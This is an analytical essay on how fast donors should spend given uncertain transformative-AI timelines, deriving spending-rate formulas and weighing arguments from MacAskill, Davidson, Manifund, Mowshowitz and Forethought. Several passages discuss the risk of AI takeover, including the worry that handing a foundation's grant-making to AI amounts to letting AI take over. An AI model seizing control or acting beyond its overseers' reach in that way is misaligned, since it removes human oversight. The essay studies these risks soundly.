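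### Averaging a separate plan for each arrival date

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, instead aims to give an equal amount each year until the singularity, after which money no longer matters. Early donations can have compounding effects and later ones benefit from better information, so a donor unsure which matters more might reasonably spread the money evenly. Dickens would give 20% of the starting wealth a year if TAI were certain to arrive in five years, and 10% a year if it were certain to arrive in ten. If the two dates were equally likely, he would put half the money into each plan, giving 15% a year for the first five years and, if TAI had not arrived by then, 5% a year for the next five.

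The logarithmic rule spends 13.3% of the starting budget in each of the first five years and 6.7% in each of the next five. The donor is certain to reach each of the first five years and has a 50% chance of reaching each of the next five, so the expected wait is 7.5 years and each later year gets half as much money. Under Dickens's plan, an extra dollar in the later years is half as likely to count, but it is added to a year with a third as much spending. If the good done grows with the logarithm of spending, that dollar does 50% more expected good than an extra dollar now, so the donor should move some money to the later years. Like Dickens's model, this calculation leaves out investment returns, an omission that commenters questioned.

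With only these two dates, the choice of plan hardly matters. Measured by logarithmic value, following Dickens's plan is as bad as losing 1.7% of the endowment. The difference is larger when the donor is less certain of the date. With a 10% chance of TAI every year, a donor using Dickens's method gives away 26% of the endowment in the first year, compared with 10% under the logarithmic rule. Using Dickens's method is then as bad as losing about a fifth of the endowment.

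More uncertainty in the forecast raises the initial yearly rate under one method and lowers it under the other. This table shows both rates for a lognormal forecast with a median of seven years, assuming no other discount.

| Sigma | Dickens | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (date known) | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 0.7 | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 23.5% | 8.7% |

Dickens averages spending rates, while the logarithmic rule averages the years until TAI. Suppose a donor thinks TAI is equally likely to arrive in 2 years or 24.5 years, each a factor of 3.5 from the seven-year median. Planning for each date separately would give spending rates of 50% and 4.1% a year, which Dickens would average to 27%. The logarithmic rule would instead use the average wait of 13.25 years, which gives a rate of 7.5%. Dickens's rate is therefore more sensitive to very early dates, and the logarithmic rate to very late ones.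 For a lognormal forecast, Dickens's rate is higher than the rate implied by the median date by a factor of e^(sigma²/2), and the logarithmic rate is lower by the same factor.

The methods also have different aims. Dickens's plan minimises the average squared difference between what the donor gives at each moment and what they would have given had they known when TAI would arrive. In hindsight, any money earmarked for the years after TAI was a mistake, so his method penalises leaving money unspent. The logarithmic rule counts only the good done before TAI. It sets aside no extra money for the possibility of an early arrival, because the first year's giving counts whether TAI arrives in year two or year forty.

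Dickens's method may suit a donor who would deeply regret dying, or losing all influence, with their money unspent. A donor who wants to do the most expected good, and thinks the value of giving is roughly logarithmic, should use the expected wait, but that depends heavily on the part of the forecast that people know least about. Dickens also tried a Pareto distribution, which has an even heavier tail than the lognormal. A standard Pareto distribution with a minimum of three years and a median of seven has an infinite expected wait. Adding a 1% discount for other risks brings the logarithmic rate to about 6.5%, whereas Dickens's own charts, with the same median, both start at around 20%.

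### Combining a fast view with a slow one

Many donors will not want to choose between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the expert panel's. Suppose a donor gives equal weight to a fast view with a hazard of 50% and a slow view with a hazard of 3%. The average hazard is 26.5%, and adding a d of 1% gives 27.5%, but this is not the share the donor should spend each year.

The donor should average the expected years under the two views, not the hazard rates. The average hazard is 26.5% only at the start, because if TAI has not arrived after a few years, the slow view is probably right. Allowing for the other risks, the expected time is 1/0.51, or about 2 years, under the fast view and 1/0.04 = 25 years under the slow view. The average is 13.5 years, so the spending rate is 1/13.5 = 7.4%.

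This rate is much closer to the 4% that suits the slow view than to the 51% that suits the fast one. A low spending rate wastes about two years of opportunities if the fast view is right, but a high one leaves the donor with very little to give for decades if the slow view is right. The result does not depend much on value being logarithmic. At a 5% return, the initial rate is 10.4% if eta is 0.5 and 6.1% if eta is 2. A donor who applied Dickens's method to the same two views would give away about 36% of the endowment in the first year.

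The calculation so far treats all years before TAI as equally important, but a year just before TAI may matter more than an ordinary year, especially to a donor funding AI safety. If every year of giving does five times as much good when the fast view is right, the initial spending rate rises from 7.4% to 17%, which is still well below the average hazard. Donors have to choose this multiplier by judging the value of grants, because timeline forecasts don't include it.

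The spending rate also depends on how much weight the donor gives the fast view. A weight of 69% would produce the 11% rate of the running example, and a weight of 90% would produce 23%.

Recent forecasting records support the view that AI progress will be fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-written solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The AI 2027 scenario was one of the most accurate forecasts, and events moved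 at 70–90% of the pace it described.

These results support putting well over half the weight on the fast view, but they are not conclusive. Todd mostly scored predictions of benchmarks and revenue a year or two ahead, while the panel's long forecast depends on whether AI can do every kind of office work at a reasonable cost. A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics could still be right about office work.

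### Revising the rate each year

Dickens advises recalculating before each donation, since the mere fact that the singularity has not happened changes the forecast. With the logarithmic rule, a quiet year has an effect that the donor can work out in advance. Under a constant hazard, nothing changes and the spending rate stays at 11%. For the donor with the two views, each quiet year is evidence for the slow one:

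| Years without TAI | Weight on the fast view | Hazard | Spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 26.5% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 38% | 21% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 28% | 16% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 9% | 7% | 4.3% |

If this donor starts with $10 million and earns 5%, they give at a rate of $742,000 a year at first and $427,000 a year after five years. By then the endowment is still worth about $9.8 million.

A donor with a narrower forecast should react differently to a delay, even if the median is the same. With a lognormal forecast, a median of seven years and no other discount, a donor whose sigma is 0.7 should raise the spending rate from 11% to 15% after five years without TAI, because they still expect arrival fairly close to the original date. With a sigma of 1, the rate is about 8.6% both at the start and after five years, and falls to 7.3% after ten.

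The logarithmic plan already allows for these changes, so a donor who recalculates after a year without TAI gets the amount originally planned. Under Dickens's method, recalculating changes the amount. With a 10% chance of TAI each year, a donor who follows the first calculation has 33% of the starting wealth left after five years, not counting investment returns. A donor who recalculates every year, as Dickens recommends, gives 26% of the remaining money each time and has 23% of the starting wealth left.

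New evidence can raise or lower the hazard rate by much more than a year without news does. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows Kokotajlo and Lifland moving their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. By August it had moved to November 2027. Forecasts from larger groups also change quickly. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers described by AI Impacts, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

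If the donor with the two views raises the weight on the fast view from 50% to 70% because of such news, the spending rate rises from 7.4% to 11.3%. More than a year and a half would have to pass without TAI before the weight fell back to 50%. A donor who can already predict the direction of the next revision should revise the weight now.

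## Deciding what money can still do once transformative AI arrives

The spending rates so far assume that money left over when TAI arrives is worthless. If even part of it could be useful afterwards, the donor should give more slowly now.

### Adding an after-arrival value to the spending rule

If the good done by giving grows with the logarithm of the amount given, a donor's total good is the good done before transformative AI arrives plus b × log(money left at arrival), where b measures how valuable money is after arrival. If b is 10, having 1% more money at arrival does as much good as giving 1% more in each of ten earlier years.

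To find the best spending rate, compare a dollar given now with a dollar kept. Suppose first that the endowment were 1% larger. The donor could make every later gift 1% larger and would have 1% more left at arrival. When value is logarithmic, a 1% increase in a year's giving does the same good however much the donor gives that year, so the benefit depends only on how many years it reaches. The expected number of years before TAI or some other risk ends the giving is 1/(d + h). The chance that TAI ends it, rather than one of the other risks, is h/(d + h), and the leftover money then counts as b further years. Together these make

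(1 + h × b)/(d + h) years.

One dollar is a share 1/W of the endowment, so keeping it is worth this number of years divided by W. Giving it now is worth 1/c. Under the best plan the two are equal, which gives

spending rate = c/W = (d + h)/(1 + h × b).

In the running example, the rate is 11% if b is 0, which makes first-year giving $1.1 million. The rate falls to 5.5% if b is 10 and 1% if b is 100, which reduces first-year giving to $550,000 and $100,000 respectively.

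If d is 1% and TAI never arrives, a donor can expect 100 more years of useful giving. A b of 100 therefore means that money matters as much after arrival as before, so the hazard drops out of the rule and the arrival date makes no difference to the plan. The table shows the rule for three hazards, with d at 1%.

| b | h = 3% | h = 10% | h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 11% | 51% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 10% | 34% |
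| 10 | 3.1% | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Even a modest b limits how much short timelines can raise the spending rate. As the hazard rises, the spending rate approaches 1/b, so at b = 10 it never exceeds 10% a year, even for a donor who expects TAI within weeks. Above b = 100, a higher hazard lowers the spending rate, because the donor is saving for a period that matters more than the present.

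The same reasoning applies when the hazard changes over time. The donor who gives equal weight to a 50% hazard and a 3% hazard expects 13.5 useful years before arrival, and there is an 86% chance that TAI arrives while the money is still usable. With b at 10, that chance adds 8.6 years, which raises the total to 22.1 years and lowers the spending rate from 7.4% to 4.5%.

### What b depends on

Suppose the donor could keep giving for L years after arrival, each of those years would matter m times as much as a year before arrival, and the chance that money is still useful is p. If L is small, b is roughly p × L × m. With two years of giving that each matter fifty times as much, and a 60% chance that money is still useful, b is 60 and the donor should spend 1.6% a year at a 10% hazard. If the chance is only 5%, b is 5 and the donor should spend 7.3% a year.

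When value is logarithmic (eta = 1), lower prices leave b, the weight on leftover money, unchanged. If a dollar buys ten times as much research after arrival, the donor gains the same amount of good however much money is left, so the plan doesn't change. At eta = 0.5, a tenfold fall in prices roughly triples b. At eta = 2, it cuts b to a tenth, because the donor can buy most of what is worth having with less money.

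A donor unsure what TAI will bring should average b across the possibilities. A 10% chance that b is 100 and a 90% chance that it is 0 give an average of 10, which halves the spending rate. So a donor can think it quite likely that leftover money will be worthless and still have good reason to keep some.

### The case for spending during the intelligence explosion

In the model, money spent during an intelligence explosion counts as money spent after arrival, so the case for saving most philanthropic money until then implies a high b. MacAskill and Davidson made that case in Forethought's July 2026 podcast episode. They also expect very high investment returns before the explosion, which is a separate reason to wait.

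MacAskill and Davidson's main argument is about labour. Charities and research groups are hard to expand because good people are hard to hire. An AI that could fully substitute for a researcher would remove this limit. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that once an AI can do a job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as it likes, without the cost of finding them. A donor could direct such researchers to biodefence, information security or AI interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. MacAskill and Davidson would also direct them to neglected armchair fields such as population ethics.

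The hiring limit is one cause of diminishing returns, so removing it would lower eta after arrival. This helps large donors most, because someone with $10 billion runs out of good people to fund long before running out of money, while someone with $10 million can still find strong projects that need it. MacAskill and Davidson accept that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, and the donor in the running example is probably one of them.

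They also expect abundant cognitive labour to change relative prices and, for a time, create "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts faster than large institutions do. By the calculation above, bargains alone are a reason to wait only if eta is below 1. They are a better reason if they include things that no money can buy today. The two also discussed how to avoid a world in which only a small elite gets superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. That problem would be far more pressing after transformative AI arrives, so it raises m.

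MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that new money might crowd out the donor's and that a richer world might offer worse opportunities, both of which would lower b. They add that spending a great deal at once might attract grifters or distort a field, and that the donor's values might drift during a long wait, which would raise d. At b = 10, a donor whose d is 10% should spend 10% a year, almost twice as much as one whose d is 1%. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that a donor could guard against drift by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution.

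MacAskill's most serious worry is that learning to give away large sums well may take a series of real-world trials, each of which must finish before the next can start. No amount of AI labour would shorten that process. If a funder needs five years of trial and error and the intelligence explosion lasts one year, most of the money will be given away badly or too late.

### Why critics want the money out sooner

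Neither MacAskill's 5% nor Manifund's 30–50% came from the spending rule, but the rule gives the value of b that each would imply. The table assumes that the giving is spread over the 3.4 years from Manifund's reply in August 2026 to the end of 2029, with no investment growth.

| Proposal | Yearly spending rate | Implied b, h = 10% | Implied b, h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% by end of 2029 | 1.5% | 63 | 66 |
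| 30% by end of 2029 | 10.5% | 0.5 | 8 |
| 50% by end of 2029 | 20% | none | 3 |

MacAskill's figure implies a b of about 65 at either hazard, so a different forecast of TAI would hardly change that value. The figure is also less extreme than it looks, because a donor who was sure TAI would never come, with the same 1% discount, would still give about 3% of the endowment by the end of 2029. Giving 5% is justified if money is roughly two-thirds as useful after TAI arrives as it would be if TAI never came. No positive b fits Manifund's upper figure at a 10% hazard, so justifying that figure would take a forecast of earlier arrival or some other reason to spend quickly.

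Manifund objects to a high b, arguing that humans have already lost influence in the world MacAskill describes. In the episode, MacAskill suggested that a donor might "offload" the running of a foundation to "some aligned AI". Manifund replied that waiting until AI is even better, then handing it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, sounds like letting AI take over. Today's AI can already do many tasks without fully replacing people, so Manifund would spend now to put AI to good use while humans still have some control over it.

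The argument is strongest against a plan to put off funding alignment research. A foundation needs to trust an AI before it can safely hand over its grant-making, and if nobody has worked out how to check whether an AI is trustworthy, the foundation cannot solve that problem later by paying the same AI to do it. The argument is weaker against a donor who funds alignment research now and saves the rest of their money for problems that aligned AI could help with.

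MacAskill still sees good opportunities today worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He thinks the best use of money is often to spend it now on things that will let donors give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. Manifund agrees, but thinks ordinary grants already do much of this, partly because new organisations need years to mature. It also sees far more to fund than MacAskill does. Its largest example is American elections, which it expects to absorb $20 billion in 2026. It argues that having wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable.

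In *AI #181*, Zvi Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers" and urged anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon to spend their philanthropic money as fast as possible on making it go well. He argued that saved money will be useless if people are dead or have collectively lost by the time it is spent. If they are winning instead, funding will be abundant and the moments of greatest leverage will have passed. He also objected that investing in AI may bring the danger sooner. He accepted that donors may hedge across different futures and save for their own use.

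This resembles ScienceMon's reasoning about global health, but Mowshowitz applies it to money that would influence how TAI goes. The argument depends on what happens after AI can do most research but before the outcome is fixed. MacAskill and Davidson want to spend during that interval, when by their account the outcome is still undecided. If the interval lasts a few weeks, or if governments and AI companies make every important decision during it, b is close to zero. If it lasts two or three years and outsiders can still hire AI labour, Mowshowitz's two cases leave out the most important period.

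### Preventing a catastrophe or improving a surviving future

MacAskill and Mowshowitz also disagree about what the money is for. Carol N, who posted Manifund's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, traced their disagreement to how much they think futures in which humanity survives differ in value. MacAskill thinks they differ enormously, so he considers steering towards the best of them worth more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees may see more clearly how to steer once the explosion has begun. Another commenter, Denkenberger, noticed that MacAskill hardly mentioned risk in the episode.

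Forethought's research note gives a way to quantify this. It separates takeover impact, which comes from making AI takeover less likely, from trajectory impact, which comes from improving the future if AI does not take over. The value of reducing takeover risk is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The value of improving the future is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

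The note measures the value of the future by the chance that it is nearly the best possible. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2035, one contributor, Mia, puts this chance at 0.27 and the other, Will (presumably MacAskill), at 0.068. Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 80%. On Will's figure, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.00068, while adding one point to the chance that a future without takeover is nearly best is worth 0.008, about twelve times as much. On Mia's figure, it is worth about three times as much. Someone who puts the chance much higher, say at 0.9, would find the two about equally valuable per point, but would have little room left to raise that chance.

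These ratios explain why the two camps choose such different values of b. A grant to prevent takeover has to work before a takeover, so the years before arrival matter a great deal, and b is small because it is measured against one of those years. Decisions about who holds power and whose values shape the future may stay open for longer, which would make b larger. The ratios do not determine how to spend a dollar, because a dollar may buy many more points of one kind than of the other.

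Improving the future is not always a reason to wait, however. In an abstract on Forethought's *Our research* page, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people cannot always delegate the challenges of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems and should be preparing now. One such challenge is extreme concentration of power, which the research note defines as fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources. If AI does not take over and full automation comes by the end of 2027, the note puts the chance of such concentration within about a century at 20–24%. An outside donor's savings would probably achieve little in such a world. Some of that risk falls after the donor would have spent the money, but a careful estimate of p should still be well below 1.

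### Which arrival dates give funders the most leverage

The same note considers whether donors should concentrate on short timelines by comparing cases where AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if AI does not take over, the future in the 2035 case is worth 30–50% more than in the 2027 case and 55–90% more than in the 2045 case. A very early arrival increases the risk that a few people seize power, and a very late one makes it more likely that authoritarian governments control the outcome.

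The 30–50% is a break-even figure. Suppose someone could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if automation comes in 2035. They should focus on 2027 only if they could cut the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points if automation comes then. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may be able to do this. It is less convinced that funders can, because there would be too little time to build projects able to use tens of billions of dollars, and it advises them to focus on dates nearer 2035. It tentatively favours even later dates for work on improving the future.

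These estimates are fragile. Multiplying Mia's printed inputs for 2045 gives 0.157, not the 0.14 in the note, and using 0.157 would lower the top of the 55–90% range to about 75%. The contributors also say they could easily have put short timelines first if they had made the estimates on another day.

The note's values also have little effect on the spending rate. For a donor who thinks the three dates are equally likely, treats money as worthless afterwards and ignores other risks, the expected wait is 9.7 years and the spending rate is 10.3%. If each gift reduces takeover risk equally in all three cases, weighting the cases by the note's values raises the rate to between 10.4% and 11.6%.

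According to the note, if automation comes in 2027, there would be little time to use human-level AI labour before superintelligence arrives. If automation comes later, progress afterwards is probably slower, and funders may have an extended period to hire such labour. A donor should therefore use a lower b for an early arrival than for a late one.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, faces this choice with the largest assets of any American charity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025. It gave about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.025% of its assets. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) adds that the Foundation approved $1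 billion in grants in the most recent eight months of 2026 and has paid out several hundred million.

At that pace of approvals, it would commit $1.5 billion a year, about 0.9% of its end-2025 assets. A donor in the running example would choose that rate if b were slightly above 100, meaning that money matters at least as much after TAI as before it. With a b of 10, the donor would choose about $9 billion a year, and with a b of 0, about $18 billion.

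Critics argue that the Foundation should spend much faster whatever happens to OpenAI. If the company keeps growing quickly, the Foundation can give away billions and still become richer. If the shares crash, the Foundation will have lost its chance to use them. If OpenAI builds TAI, the Foundation will have enormous wealth that nobody needs, since the company's mission is to make that technology benefit everyone. The critics assume that b is near zero in this last case.

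Defenders of patience answer that a recipient offered $100 now or $10,000 in six years would often choose to wait. If OpenAI comes to own much of the world's wealth, the Foundation's stake might be the largest sum ever set aside for the public, and giving it away early would be a serious mistake. This argument requires that money still determines who gets what after TAI arrives, and it also depends on eta. If TAI multiplies the Foundation's wealth a hundredfold, b stays the same under logarithmic value and rises tenfold at eta = 0.5. At eta = 2, b falls to a hundredth of its previous value, because a foundation that rich would already have paid for the most useful things.

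A low spending rate in the first years is weak evidence of what the Foundation believes about b. Giving away billions well is difficult, and a new foundation that rushes may attract fraud and poor research. The critics reply that the Foundation could hire experienced grant-makers and, in the meantime, give a few billion dollars to established global health charities. A published target for 2028 would be better evidence of its view than its grants so far.

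### Choosing b and knowing when to change it

A donor can compare the losses from different mistakes before settling on a value. The table shows these losses for the running example, again as shares of the starting endowment.

| Spending rate | Loss if b is 0 | Loss if b is 10 | Loss if b is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | none | 14% | 50% |
| 5.5% | 18% | none | 22% |
| 1% | 77% | 36% | none |

Spending 5.5% a year never loses more than 22%, so it is a reasonable hedge for a donor who distrusts every estimate of b. It does not maximise expected good, however. To do that, a donor who thinks b is equally likely to be 0 or 100 would use the average of 50 and spend 1.8% a year. This donor would lose about 62% if leftover money turns out to be worthless, but accepts that risk because each percent of the endowment does eleven times as much good when b is 100 as when it is 0. Anyone who follows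 this reasoning should be fairly sure that the high value is realistic.

Funders can test part of the labour argument by having AI systems do some of their research and grant evaluation and asking experts to compare the results with staff work. If AI can do the work but new programmes still need years of real-world trials, MacAskill's worry is justified and b should fall. If AI lets organisations grow quickly without hiring, money looks easier to spend well both today and after arrival, so the donor should raise b only if the advantage would be much greater after arrival.

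The speed of AI progress affects how long the useful window lasts. Signs that AI research will speed up gradually over several years should raise b, and signs of a sudden jump in capability should lower it. Donors also need to be able to buy AI labour. If developers keep their strongest models for internal use, or a government reserves them, even a wealthy donor may be able to buy very little of the labour MacAskill and Davidson have in mind.

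Political changes affect p. A donor should lower b if a few people in a company or government gain control of advanced AI without effective checks, or if researchers remain unable to tell whether an AI is trustworthy. Large new government spending on AI safety would also lower b by making late donations less necessary. Laws that protect private property and give outsiders access to advanced AI would raise b.

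News that halves b raises spending by more when b is already low. At a 10% hazard, cutting b from 100 to 50 raises the spending rate from 1% to 1.8%, an extra $83,000 in the first year. Cutting it from 10 to 5 raises the rate from 5.5% to 7.3%, an extra $183,000.

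## Allowing for lead times and closing windows

Money given before TAI arrives can still come too late. A new research group has to hire people before it can discover anything, and an author may need years to finish a book. Closing windows are a reason to spend faster, but these lead times can raise the optimal spending rate, lower it or leave it unchanged, even though donors often cite both as reasons to hurry.

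### How a lead time moves the deadline

Suppose the donor knows that TAI will arrive in exactly five years and that money will be worthless afterwards. If we ignore investment returns and other risks, the best plan under logarithmic value is to give 20% of the starting endowment each year. If every grant takes two years to work, anything given in the last two years is wasted, so the donor should give a third of the endowment in each of the first three years.

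Now suppose instead that the hazard is a constant 10%. A grant made at time t succeeds only if TAI is still absent two years later, and the probability of that is

e^(−h(t + 2)) = e^(−2h) × e^(−ht).

The factor e^(−2h) is about 0.82 for every grant, whenever the donor makes it, so it does not make one year better than another for giving. The donor still spends 11% a year, but the grants do about 82% as much good in expectation.

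The two cases differ because a known date creates a final period when new grants can't finish in time, so the donor spends that money earlier. A constant hazard creates no such period, because if TAI has not arrived by year eight, a grant made then has the same 82% chance of finishing in time as a grant made today.

Most forecasts fall somewhere between these cases. If L is the lead time, the donor should earmark money for each date in proportion to S(t + L), the chance that a grant made then will finish before TAI. Under logarithmic value this gives

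spending rate = 1 / (expected years left once L years have passed without TAI).

The donor should spend now at the rate they would choose L years from now if TAI had still not arrived. The table applies this rule to forecasts from earlier sections. The first two rows use no other discount, and the rest set d at 1%.

| Forecast | No lead time | Two-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Certain arrival in five years | 20% | 33% |
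| Lognormal, median seven years, sigma 0.7 | 11% | 14% |
| Constant 10% hazard | 11% | 11% |
| Equal weight on 50% and 3% hazards | 7.4% | 5.4% |

In the last row, the lead time slows spending. If the fast view is right, a two-year grant has only a 37% chance of finishing in time. Most of the grant's expected good comes from the case where the slow view is right, and in that case the donor probably has decades.

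A long lead time does not rule a project out. Ord gives the example of a book that has a one-in-five chance of appearing too late but still keeps 80% of its expected value. A project faces that same risk if it takes a little over two years at a 10% hazard, or just over five months at a 50% hazard.

Some successful grants have taken longer than that. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) follows Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training. Timaeus got its first $143,000 in August 2023 for a planned six-month project. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, an alignment organisation that received a $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that if Timaeus deserves credit for a fifth of that grant, its 2023 funders earned a 53-fold return. Money raised is a poor measure of good done, and Manifund chose an unusually successful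 grant. Even so, the merger announcement came almost three years after the first funding. A similar project starting today would have about a 75% chance of reaching that stage before TAI at a 10% hazard, and a 24% chance at 50%.

Lead times also strengthen the case for holding money until after arrival. If grants made before arrival lose 18% of their value to the delay, and money held at arrival can have its effect at once, b rises by a factor of 1/0.82. The spending rate becomes (d + h)/(1 + h × b × e^(hL)). With b at 10 and a two-year lead, the rate falls from 5.5% to 5.0% at a 10% hazard, and from 8.5% to 3.5% at a 50% hazard. If grants made after arrival would also take years to work, b is lower and this effect may vanish.

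### Adding a rate for closing windows

Let k be the yearly rate at which the value of giving falls before TAI arrives. This multiplies the weight on giving in year t by e^(−kt), so the total discount rate becomes d + h + k. In the running example, a k of 10% raises the spending rate from 11% to 21%. If giving opportunities are improving, k is negative, and a k of −5% lowers the spending rate to 6%.

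The donor can estimate k from how much less good an extra dollar will do in two years if yearly spending stays the same. If it will do half as much, k is ln 2 / 2, or 35%, and the spending rate is 46%. Rising prices do not count towards k, because price changes do not change the best spending rate when value is logarithmic.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guess that grants to influence AI developers became less effective as more groups competed for that influence. They guess that a given amount of spending bought 90% as much influence in 2017 as in 2015, and 60% as much in 2022. That is a k of about 7% a year, which would raise the spending rate to 18%. Cook reports spending as little as five minutes on some of these guesses.

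Influence also fades in their model, by about half every 2.8 years, partly because the developers a funder knows may fall behind others. This would be a reason to wait if the donor knew when AGI would arrive. Spending a year later would buy 7% less influence, but that influence would have a year less to fade, so about 19% more would remain when AGI arrived. But with a constant hazard, fading reduces the value of every grant by the same proportion, so it has no more effect on timing than a lead time does.

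Later years can also matter more than earlier ones, which lowers k. *Timelines to what?* compares taking a master's degree with working through 2027 and 2028. The degree looks better if the years after it matter more, even though TAI is more likely to have arrived by then.

### When adding the rates is wrong

As with d, adding k to h is correct if the two risks are independent. If a change of government unrelated to AI has a 10% chance each year of ending a programme, the total discount rate is 21%.

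Suppose governments will take control of the leading AI projects a year before TAI and shut out outside funders. The donor faces a 10% yearly chance of losing the opportunity and a 10% yearly chance of TAI. Adding the two chances would count the same risk twice, because the window closes only when TAI is a year away. The early closing is equivalent to a one-year lead time, and the spending rate stays at 11%.

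Adding an average k to each hazard also gives the wrong spending rate when windows close fastest in the worlds where TAI comes soonest. Suppose the donor who gives equal weight to a 50% and a 3% hazard expects k to be 20% under the fast view and 2% under the slow one. Using the average k of 11% in both views gives a spending rate of 24%. As with the hazards alone, the donor should instead add the rates within each view and then average the expected useful years. These are 1.4 and 16.7, which give a spending rate of only 11%.

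### Which windows were closing in 2026

Elections are the clearest example. Before the American midterms in November, advocates of fast giving argued that the results would shape what candidates said about AI in 2028. That window has closed, but the next is open until November 2028, and Manifund thinks spending on that election will probably be much higher. The chance of reaching it before TAI is 82% at a 10% annual hazard and 38% at a 50% hazard. Elections are better modelled as a series of deadlines than as a steady k.

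Some political grants also have long lead times. According to Forethought's research note, backing candidates for state or junior national office is more valuable if full automation of AI research comes in 2035 or 2045, because they then have time to use those posts as stepping stones. The note makes a similar point about outreach to school and university students. By contrast, detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if automation comes by the end of 2027.

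Another argument is that the first groups to define the terms of AI policy will influence everyone who joins the debate later. If so, the window will not reopen after the next election, and k is positive. The size of k is hard to guess because a serious accident or a sudden rise in unemployment could replace those early terms.

People who want faster giving also point out that officials and journalists trust organisations with years of good work behind them, and that a late donor cannot buy those years. Credibility therefore has a lead time rather than a closing window. The lead time justifies faster spending if the donor expects to need the credibility by a particular date, such as the 2028 election, or has a fairly narrow forecast for when TAI will arrive, but not if the donor assumes a constant hazard of TAI arriving.

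Manifund's broader point is that new organisations need years to mature. They have to work out what to do, build trust among their staff and gain legitimacy outside, while funders need practice at giving. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), an update from one of the largest funders of AI safety, makes much the same case and concludes that resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years. It doesn't say how much more, but a 20% difference would make k 9% and the spending rate in the running example 20%. The argument is most convincing for grants that make later grants more effective, and weaker for grants to an established charity that could expand just as easily in 2028.

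### Work that is better done later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) gives the main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

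That applied mainly to direct work on particular risks. Ord favoured early work on choosing a better direction, on lasting improvements to skills and organisations, and on growth, such as recruiting people who go on to recruit others. Growth or a better direction might multiply the value of early labour tenfold. Ord also counted serial depth, where each stage of research has to wait for the one before, as a reason to start early, but was least certain of it. Examples from business suggested allowing a couple of years at most for this.

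Ord was writing when surveyed experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. A tenfold gain from waiting thirty years corresponds to a k of about −8% a year, which would cut the running example's spending rate from 11% to 3%. But a donor who expects TAI within a few years can already see much more of the problem than Ord could. Some of what remains unclear may be easier to study with AI help. *Which questions can't we punt?* argues that people can leave many decisions about extremely advanced AI until somewhat better AI is available, and should concentrate on what humans need to understand in the next few years.

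*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argued that uncertainty about the deadline strengthens the case for early direct work. If AI arrives early, only the people already working on the problem can help, and each extra hour counts for more because the total is small. The paper compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at the following 50, using median guesses from a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, but that work on it would be 1.5 times as well targeted, and they expected the later problem to receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these three factors, extra work on early arrival is about 3.3 times as valuable. A second model, which counted only how work today attracts more work later, gave 0.66, favouring the later problem. Forecasters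 now give early arrival far more weight than 0.22 implies, which raises both results.

When the Effective Altruism Forum promoted Ord's essay again in January 2026, one commenter thought the community should have invested more in growth and less in research, because it lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. But research can also help a community grow. In 2014 another commenter had told Ord that interesting research attracts people who want to do it, while talking about research attracts people who like to talk. Ord accepted that some early research was necessary for this reason.

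### Giving each type of grant its own budget

These considerations differ so much between grants that a single k for the whole endowment will usually be wrong. Suppose election grants and research grants are equally valuable today, and the value of each is logarithmic in its own yearly spending. Election grants have a k of 40% a year because their window is closing, while research has a k of zero. With a 10% hazard and d at 1%, election grants have 1/0.51 = 2.0 expected useful years and research has 1/0.11 = 9.1.

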